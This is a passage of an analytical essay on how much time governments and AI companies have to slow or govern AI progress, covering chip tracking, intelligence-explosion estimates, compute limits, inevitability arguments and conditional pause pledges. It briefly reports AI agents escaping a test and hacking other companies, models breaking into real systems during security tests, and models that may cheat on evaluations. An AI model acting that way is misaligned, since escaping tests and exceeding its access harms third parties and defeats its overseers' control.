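The two kinds also reinforce each other, because the training capacity of untracked chips depends on their number multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose the number of untracked chips doubles each year (an invented figure) and efficiency triples (the bottom of Barnett's range). Their capacity then grows sixfold in a year, whereas without algorithmic progress it would only double. Slowing the race would therefore give governments a good deal more time, but they would have to use it to start tracking chips. If they paused AI research for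 two years without tracking chips, they might find a limit harder to enforce at the end of the pause than at the beginning.

### Acting before an invisible line

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. It is unclear how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed such a point, so Barnett advises them to act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

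Recent events at Anthropic support the claim that people notice thresholds late. Under the company's safety framework, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when AI plausibly makes it twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment in the same week that Anthropic had already crossed it. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30% this year. Anthropic had written this threshold down in advance and collected data on it, whereas most of the points of no return on Barnett's list have no agreed measure.

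But the advice to act early doesn't follow from ignorance alone. It also depends on what waiting is likely to cost:

expected loss from waiting = chance of passing the point during the wait × chance that governments would have used the option × value of using it

If the chance of passing the point of no return is 10%, multiplying it by the other invented figures, 20% and 1,000 units, gives an expected loss of 20 units. Any measure that has a smaller downside is then worth taking now. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 0.2 units and few measures are worth taking. If the point of no return is invisible, it might be ten years away, or we might have passed it already, in which case acting this year would achieve little.

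Supporters of racing can use the same reasoning to argue that, because nobody knows how large a rival's lead has to be before it becomes permanent, the United States should go as fast as possible while it is ahead. Barnett's argument is more convincing only where the precautions are cheap and a government could later drop them. Tracking chips, funding research into monitoring, and requiring developers to report what their models can do, all of which Barnett recommends, meet those conditions reasonably well. Export controls on chip-making equipment meet them less well. Barnett wants these controls to keep the supply chain concentrated, but they also give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

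### How far AI could compress progress

These calculations assume that progress continues at roughly its current rate. It could become much faster if AI systems took over all the research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the speed-up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power.

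Forethought considers a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900 while its computing power stays constant. In this scenario, Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. It gives 40% and 10% for the same amounts of progress within four months. A year of progress here means the field's recent annual progress from software and computing power combined.

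The result depends on three quantities: the initial speed-up, whether progress then accelerates or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. Its median estimate of the initial speed-up is eightfold, which would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. After that,

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

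where r is the return on research effort and p is smaller if adding more researchers in parallel helps less. If r is above 1, research effort grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With Forethought's median r of 1.2 and an illustrative p of 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time. With an r of 0.8, it takes about 9% more. Forethought's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it can't rule out either case. In the full model, r also falls as software approaches its limit.

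If three years of progress fit into one, an 18-month delay would span four and a half years of progress at the old rate. Forethought warns against putting much faith in its specific numbers. The scenario also assumes that the company never pauses to understand its systems or check their safety. The amount of compression therefore depends partly on whether companies choose to pause, and the people who can make that choice are mostly inside the companies.

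The starting point may be close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would choose over the world's best human researchers. Before the revision, even the group member who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it doesn't keep accelerating afterwards, and thinks society couldn't handle even that speed.

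### Limits from computing power and construction

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't create more of it just by thinking faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a formula that economists apply to labour and capital. With computing power fixed and the two inputs weighted equally, unlimited research labour can speed up software progress by at most

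2^(−1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily labour can substitute for computing power. It is negative if neither can fully replace the other, and the ceiling on speed disappears as ρ approaches zero. In American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times the current speed. Estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about two to about 100 times the current speed.

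Forethought considers the lower ceilings implausible for AI research. The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas full automation would change it by several powers of ten. They also cover additional workers but not smarter ones. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs has already fallen, apparently without slowing the research. This weakens the objection that only these large experiments count and that better algorithms don't add to their number. Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of at least five years' worth of progress in under a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. The estimate of 60% for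 three years is from a different model, which sets ρ to zero and so has no ceiling.

METR's assessment of Anthropic has since provided some evidence on this objection. Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out its strongest versions, in which more labour makes little difference unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

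Some algorithms bring large benefits only in large training runs, so automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never find or benefit from them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for such an explosion. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months, but this is a guess about data the companies don't publish.

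Construction imposes a slower limit on growth in computing power. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It also expected investors to expand gradually and wait for returns, which looks too cautious now that five companies are on course to invest about $770 billion in one year. A determined company can sometimes beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

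The time it takes to build chip factories helps governments keep track of new chips. Barnett considers new chips easier to track than those already sold because only a few factories make them, and that number can't grow quickly if each new factory takes four to five years to build. These construction times don't prevent the compression that Forethought describes, since its model assumes no additional hardware.

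### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a broader reason to think that society has time. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products. Companies can improve a model in months, but to benefit from it, an organisation has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. When factories replaced steam with electricity, productivity gains took decades because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades too, especially where errors are dangerous. They argue that governments could respond to problems as they appear, and should concentrate on making society resilient.

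The evidence on messy work gives them some support. In Naam's comparison, models manage much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest, even though both companies have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. Medicine is another example. AI may soon design many more drugs, but a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

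Slow adoption keeps open the options that concern how people use AI. Hospitals, courts and schools can wait, and a society that doesn't yet depend on AI can restrain it more easily. But most of Barnett's irreversible pathways don't require anyone outside a few companies to adopt anything. One company can train a dangerous model, and one thief can copy it. More efficient algorithms spread through research papers, and AI developers are unusually quick to use their own products. Adoption limits may therefore delay the benefits of AI for longer than some of the dangers, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval and a criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't. Amodei has a similar worry about medicine and wants regulators to prepare faster approvals.

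### What faster progress opens

More capable models give policymakers better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, according to Amodei, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported laws that required developers only to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. This situation is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

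Amodei thinks the evidence changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious cybersecurity risks. He now supports mandatory testing by outside experts and wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. He also says policymakers have become more willing to act. Amodei has an interest in describing his company's products as powerful, but it is easier to write a test for a danger a model has demonstrated than for one people only expect.

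Better evidence isn't guaranteed, however. As models improve, existing tests become too easy, and METR needs longer and more expensive tasks to measure them. Measuring a 99% time horizon, which would matter for work where failures are serious, would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, according to METR. The most informative data may also stay inside the companies, as most of it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

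Incidents and striking findings also attract attention. The Associated Press covered METR's assessment the day it appeared, and Scripps News carried the story to local television stations in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Earlier in the year, models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

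The public is already uneasy. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Each poll measures concern at one moment, so neither proves that it has risen. The polls also don't show what people would give up for slower development, or whether they would vote on the issue. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An international agreement would need support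 in both sets of regions.

AI can help with safety work too. METR uses language models to flag test runs in which a model may have cheated, and people make the final decision. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's check of METR's results, which one person published nine days after METR's update. In Forethought's scenario, 1% of a company's automated labour would do nine times the work of its entire former research staff. A company that devoted that 1% to safety could do far more safety research than any company does today.

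But AI is most useful where a computer can check the answer, and much of safety research can't be checked that way. Fixing a software vulnerability has a clear test of success, but deciding which dangers to test for doesn't, and METR's staff found the models' attempts at it useless. Human work also still limits the pace. A full set of METR's test runs would in theory take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because people have to repair tasks and review suspicious results. As long as this is so, faster AI research is likely to speed up capabilities more than safety.

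### Whether the openings come early enough

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments suddenly act on matters they have ignored for years. He described three streams that normally run separately. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. In the second, specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, which includes public mood, elections and changes of government. A policy window opens when a problem or a political change gives supporters of a proposal the chance to join all three streams. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

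By this account, AI policy in the United States has had the conditions for a policy window in 2026. METR's findings and the security incidents have made the problem visible, the polls suggest a favourable public mood, and members of Congress have bills ready. A policy window is a chance to get a proposal adopted. It differs from a window of influence because it can open after the option that the proposal was meant to protect is no longer available.

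The opening comes early enough only if

time to pass a law + time for the law to start < time left before the point of no return

Suppose an incident leads Congress to pass a law within a year, which would be quick, and the law takes effect 18 months later. In those 30 months, the time horizon would grow about 320-fold at METR's current rate, compared with about 20-fold at the 2025 rate. Amodei worries that early government actions are already at least a year behind AI's progress, and at the current rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year.

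Some of Barnett's pathways would still be useful if they opened late. A crisis might persuade rival states to accept inspections, which Barnett thinks leaders would refuse today. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Governments could also start tracking chips late, though it would be more expensive and more chips would already be missing.

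More efficient algorithms and dangerous models leave less room for delay. A warning then has to come from a model that is alarming but not yet catastrophic. Amodei expects roughly this order, with cyber risks now, biological risks perhaps soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI soon after. If the dangers arrive one at a time, each could create a chance to pass new policy before the next. But a company might discover a catastrophic ability in a model it has already trained, and by then nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

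## Whether AI development goes ahead regardless of who takes part

The third premise is that some actors' choices can still change the outcome. Many people who build AI doubt this. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will invent it.

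The inevitability thesis, that AI development goes ahead regardless of who takes part, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that nothing can prevent advanced AI or delay it by much. The weak version is that no single company, person or country can, though several acting together might. Trying to slow the race is a waste of effort if the strong version is true, but if only the weak version is true, the effort should go into getting others to act at the same time.

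### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend something close to the strong version in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) They argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, and that inventors take the next step soon after it becomes possible, often several of them at once. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

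These coincidences show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall hadn't found the process, Héroult would still have found it that year. That supports the weak version of the thesis, but nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so it isn't evidence about whether a society that objected to a technology would get it anyway. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out the inventions that everyone overlooked. Grace (2022) gives penicillin as an example in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

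The second argument is that AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would soon fall behind. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have restrained nuclear energy and human cloning, but say that nuclear energy has cheap substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

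However, they concede that regulation might delay such a technology. This is a large concession, because a ten-year delay would be enough for many of the things people want to do before advanced AI arrives. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat a temporary delay as worthless.

Eisikovits (2024) points out in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that companies that sell AI also benefit if the public thinks it is inevitable. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement. Drago observes in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, that people who really thought their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. The advertisement doesn't refute the thesis, but it suggests that Mechanize thinks the timing can still change.

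The weak version, that AI development would continue without any one developer, has better support. At least seven developers release flagship models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

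These statements are mainly about what a company would lose by slowing down. They don't show that slowing down would achieve nothing. The company's losses don't determine how much good a slowdown would do, and one that the company couldn't sustain might still do a lot.

### What inevitability leaves open

Even if someone is certain to build advanced AI, it could matter who does. One of Barnett and colleagues' own examples, the telephone, illustrates this. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day in 1876. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The world would have had telephones either way, but a few hours between filings helped to decide who owned the rights. In the 2013 model of a race, the chance of disaster depends entirely on the winner's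 precautions, so who wins could matter more than when.

People may also be able to influence the order in which technologies are invented, although Barnett and colleagues deny it. Drago argues that defences against hacking need not come after better methods of attack, and that governments made renewable energy competitive by subsidising it before it could pay for itself. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale by using Claude Mythos Preview in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found over ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems in the programme's first weeks. Finding vulnerabilities only helps if someone fixes them before attackers find them, and Anthropic says patching has become the bottleneck.

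Safeguards vary even more between countries. France and Italy had access to the same nuclear technology, yet France built many reactors and Italy banned them. Schools across the United States have started to ban smartphones, which Eisikovits describes as reversing something people had come to see as a fact of life. The phones still exist, but the bans changed where children use them, and that kind of choice remains possible even under the strong version of the thesis.

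### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

The historical record contradicts the broadest claims of inevitability. In *Paths Untaken*, an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas (2022) lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. States deliberately abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas also includes AI, because a shift of funding and attention to a rival approach may have delayed early work on neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades.

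Grace also gives examples of valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any scientists try to clone humans, even though no explicit international agreement seems to be stopping them.

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test, because they had no substitute and many states built them. Maas' figures show that most states that considered such weapons still decided against them. Both can be true, because restraint limited the number of nuclear powers but did not prevent the weapons from being invented. Limiting the number of countries that build AI might not be enough if a single system could cause a global catastrophe.

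The research group AI Impacts has investigated a few cases more closely, including nuclear power and geoengineering.

**Nuclear power.** At first, each doubling of total reactor capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, this changed around 1970, when regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn from building plants or to test new designs, so reactors stayed expensive and utilities had another reason not to build them. American safety oversight made construction about ten times as expensive. By avoiding nuclear power, some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.

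Accidents strengthened the opposition to nuclear power. Opponents still cite Fukushima, and much of the public took the Chernobyl disaster as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to design better reactors. Regulators expected to be blamed if they approved a plant that failed, but not for the deaths from air pollution that another plant might have prevented.

Geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Scientists have known of the idea since 1974, but for decades they treated research on it as taboo. The editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Even so, small campaign groups have stopped outdoor experiments.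 They object partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, though it is hard to show this without experiments.

AI Impacts admits that the lack of deployment proves little, because the particles would take effect within months to years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. The lack of research is harder to explain without the taboo.

| | Who can collect the profit | Military value | Ease of concealment |
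|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities, in part; much of the benefit is cleaner air for everyone | Mostly indirect, through materials for weapons | Low, because a reactor is a large and recognisable building |
| Geoengineering | Almost nobody, because every country shares the cooler climate | Little | Low for a global programme, higher for research |
| Advanced AI | Developers and their customers | High | Low for large data centres, much higher for what runs inside them |

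AI is harder to restrain than either technology on all three counts. A company can charge for AI, so it doesn't need governments to reward it for a public benefit. AI Impacts points out that inspectors could struggle to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. Restrictions on deployment slowed nuclear power's development by limiting engineers' experience, but an AI company may be able to gain experience by using its models internally.

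Biological weapons probably resemble AI more closely in military value and ease of concealment. Maas reports that various programmes were slow or produced weapons of limited use, which is somewhat encouraging. But AI Impacts cites the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

So the two detailed cases refute the claim that people always build valuable technologies, but they hardly test Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim about quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that nobody could refute the narrower claim, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The defenders could avoid this problem by stating in advance how large an advantage has to be to count as decisive. Most people on both sides already expect the advantage from AI to be very large.

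### Why the record is incomplete

A technology that nobody built leaves fewer traces than one that changed the world. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how common restraint is. As an invented example, suppose societies had the chance to build 100 tempting technologies, built 70 and gave up 30, and that only five of the 30 left clear records. A historian would find 75 technologies and conclude that societies had given up about 7% of them, when the true figure was 30%.

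Even when records survive, people may misread why a technology was abandoned. If a state gave up a weapon because of its risks, later generations may assume that the weapon could never have worked. People may also mistake a technical failure for a choice. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries would explain it at least as well. Counting every failed machine as an example of restraint would make the record too encouraging. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains only three investigated cases of restraint, and its other examples are merely plausible.

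Maas doesn't conclude that restraining AI would be easy. Past restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, Maas judged these features weak or absent for AI. The American polls suggest that public dislike has since become a more plausible source of restraint. But AI now earns far more money while more advanced systems are being developed, and several companies control it.

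### Measuring replaceability

The weak version of the thesis rests on replaceability, the degree to which others would do an actor's work if that actor did not:

replaceability = work that others take over ÷ work that the actor stops doing

If a company stops its research, the field slows down only by the part that nobody replaces:

slowdown = company's share of the research × (1 − replaceability)

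Suppose a company does 25% of all frontier research and leaves the field, and its rivals replace 80% of its work. The field slows by 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, so progress that would have taken 36 months takes 36 ÷ 0.95, or about 38. The company has given up its whole business to delay that progress by about two months.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions. All the figures in this table are invented.

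| What happens | Speed of the field | Time for 36 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals replace 80% of the company's work | 95% | 38 months |
| The same, but the departure persuades rivals to work 10% more slowly | 85.5% | 42 months |
| Rivals replace only half the work, and their own research slows by 10% without the leader's ideas | 80% | 45 months |
| Three companies of this size leave together, and the rest replace 20% of their work | 40% | 90 months |

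In the second row, the company's departure gains more time by influencing its rivals than by ending its own research. A departure might persuade others because it is a costly signal. Customers, investors and politicians may doubt a company that warns of danger while selling its product, but they would find it harder to dismiss one that gave up the revenue.

The third row describes rivals that have been following the leader. They may copy its methods, or avoid dead ends by seeing which of its products work. Without the leader, they have to explore more themselves. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the company thinks its findings would help rivals, which makes complete replacement less likely.

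Replaceability can also exceed 100%. If the departing company's engineers and chips go to a rival that uses them more intensively, the field speeds up. A departure might change how much care developers take even if the field's speed stays the same. In the 2013 model, a team's departure can widen the leader's advantage, which lets the leader take more precautions. Replaceability therefore needs a separate estimate for each outcome, since a company may have little effect on when advanced AI arrives but a large effect on how safe it is.

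### Pausing alone and pausing together

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that the world lacks. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticises similar reasoning in an essay by Amodei. He reads the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others will go ahead regardless.

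Anthropic's argument is consistent with its "race to the top" strategy, under which it matters a great deal which company leads. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of four companies believes it is more careful than the other three, each has a reason to continue, and at least three of them are wrong.

The argument also assumes that rivals would not respond much, though the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan both suggest that competitors would slow down at least partly. A public pause might also do more to start the deliberation than Anthropic allows. But a company can probably pause convincingly only once. If nobody followed and it had to resume, it would have lost money, staff and credibility, and people might take its next warning less seriously.

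The length of a pause also matters. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI was forced to pause model training by a security breach in July 2026, in which its agents escaped from a test and hacked into other companies. Anthropic has also delayed training, and both companies are still among the leaders, so competitive pressure doesn't prevent every short pause. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, thinks the leading American companies could slow down together for about a month without losing their lead to China.

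In a conditional pledge, a company promises to stop if enough others stop too, so it doesn't have to act first or alone. Such pledges are effective because the companies most able to take over the work also stop, so less of it is replaced. In the table's last row, three companies leave together and the slowdown is 60%, whereas three separate departures with 80% replacement would add up to only 15%.

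Axios and Martin describe the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it would break the pledge as soon as it could do so undetected. But Fudenberg and Koh found conditions under which each firm prefers to pace as long as the other does. If those conditions hold, the companies mainly need confidence in each other, which a pledge can help provide. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

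Anthropic has made a conditional pledge of this kind, saying it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a binding promise. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but its pledge sets none. Methods for verifying a pause don't exist yet either. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued might take the lead. The pledge doesn't require Anthropic to do anything for now, but other companies could hold Anthropic to it if verification becomes possible.

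Employees could make conditional pledges too. Grace suggests helping researchers agree to jointly stop work that they fear could kill everyone. A company can replace one engineer who resigns, but if half of a specialised team resigns, it may have nobody left who can train the replacements. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't go this far. Its signatories ask the American government to support tools for slowing down but don't promise to stop work.

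### Joining, leaving and being dismissed

For a person who is considering a job at an AI company, the relevant comparison is with whoever would get the job instead:

effect of joining = your work − the replacement's work + your influence on colleagues

If you would do ten units of useful work in a job and the next candidate would do nine, taking the job adds only one, or slightly more if the next candidate then does something useful elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to leaving. A researcher can't consistently claim both that resigning would change nothing because the company would find someone just as good, and that staying makes the company safer because nobody else would do the work as well, unless the two claims concern different contributions. For example, an engineer might be easy to replace at making models faster but unusually willing to object to an unsafe release.

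The pay of leading researchers suggests that some are hard to replace, but it doesn't prove that they are irreplaceable. Drago writes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. For a company that hopes to win a trillion-dollar market, $1.5 billion is worth paying for anyone who raises its chance of success by 0.15 percentage points. A researcher who is slightly better than the next candidate could therefore be worth the salary but barely change when advanced AI arrives.

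Staff may also become easier to replace. If the share of research that AI can lead keeps rising, a threat to resign will have less effect each year, so employees may lose their influence before their employers do.

Influence from inside a company also depends on the employer's consent, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on 1 October that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had confirmed that three employees mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, breaking its policies and the trust its work requires. The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

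The employees were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from 9 October, reports their account. Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about the violations.

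Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish even well-meant leaks, but it can also use a confidentiality rule against people whose work has become inconvenient. Either way, the dismissals affect more than the three people's own work, much of which OpenAI could presumably assign to others. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement over safety. If 100 remaining researchers each became 5% less effective at raising concerns (again an invented figure), OpenAI would lose as much of this work as if it had dismissed five more of them.

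### Scarce roles and control of chips

The argument that "someone else will do it" is most convincing when many people could do the same work in the same way. It is less convincing for a person with unusual authority, such as an executive who can delay a release or an official who drafts chip export rules, because a successor with the same skills might make a different decision. The climate journal's editor who broke the taboo on geoengineering also had unusual authority, since few of the many scientists who could have written a paper on the subject could have made it respectable for everyone else.

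The argument is weaker still for governments that control chips. A government's decision covers every company under its control, so those companies cannot take over each other's work. Competitors abroad need chips to expand, and new chip factories take years to build. Suppose the American government slowed its developers by 20%, that they did 75% of the world's frontier research, and that foreign rivals made up a fifth of the loss. The field would slow by 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, and 36 months of progress would take about 41. The roughly five months gained would be more than twice the delay from a company with a quarter of the field leaving completely.

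The 75% figure is the American share of known large-cluster computing power in 2025, which is only a rough guide to the American share of research. Foreign rivals might also replace more of the work as they built their own chip industries. But that would take time, and over one or two years the delay could matter more than how much they could eventually replace. The weak version of the thesis may therefore be true of almost every company and employee but not of the United States.

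## When work on safety and governance does the most good

People who can still change the outcome also have to decide when to try. The advice to act early is sound if an hour of work achieves more now than it would later. That is true of some kinds of work but not others, and it depends heavily on how much time is left.

### Ord's reasons for working early or late

The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one reason to work late and four reasons to work early on risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The reason to work late is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make one kind of AI safe, then find that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would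 have done the work anyway.

Course setting, which means checking whether a group is working on the right things, does more good early. A group that is training the wrong specialists wastes less if it finds out in its second year than in its tenth. Self-improvement also does more good early, because someone who gains a degree or political influence sooner has longer to use it.

Growth means using labour to obtain more labour. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster because its recruits bring in others, at least until the most interested people have joined. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work.

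The last reason to start early is serial depth, the number of stages that have to follow one another. Extra builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is built, and deep research may be similar. Ord is least certain about this reason because examples from business suggest starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord thinks these effects are large enough that research on specific risks could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and course setting, and leave most research on specific risks until later.

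He added, as a caveat, that early research can show whether a risk is credible, give a field academic standing, or help with recruitment, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to keep together. He also warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

### When 30 years become three

Ord gave this advice on the assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He inferred this from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers.

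Movement building and investment lose most of their advantage when only a few years are left, because they need time to grow. For one hour of movement building to produce a hundred hours of work over 30 years, the work has to grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, one hour becomes only 1.6 hours in three years. Money invested at 3% above inflation doubles in about 24 years but gains only 9% in three.

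Nearsightedness also matters less, because researchers can experiment on systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones. The tenfold penalty on early research and the tenfold bonus for growth therefore both shrink. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building and course setting, to flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. Someone who expects advanced AI in three years should mostly start with the specialist work.

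Course setting keeps more of its value because it takes little time. A month spent comparing research plans uses less than 3% of three years, and a group that chooses badly may have no time to recover. Serial depth becomes a limit on what is possible rather than a reason to start soon, since a project with four one-year stages that must be done in order can't finish in three years, however many people join it.

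One of Ord's reasons for waiting has become stronger, though. He noted that later tools might make research easier, and AI may soon do in days what takes a researcher months. That is a reason to postpone well-defined tasks whose results a computer can check, and to spend time now on things AI can't yet do, such as persuading a government to trust an inspection scheme. But a racing company may not leave enough time for people who plan to use AI for safety research at the last moment.

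### The Collingridge dilemma

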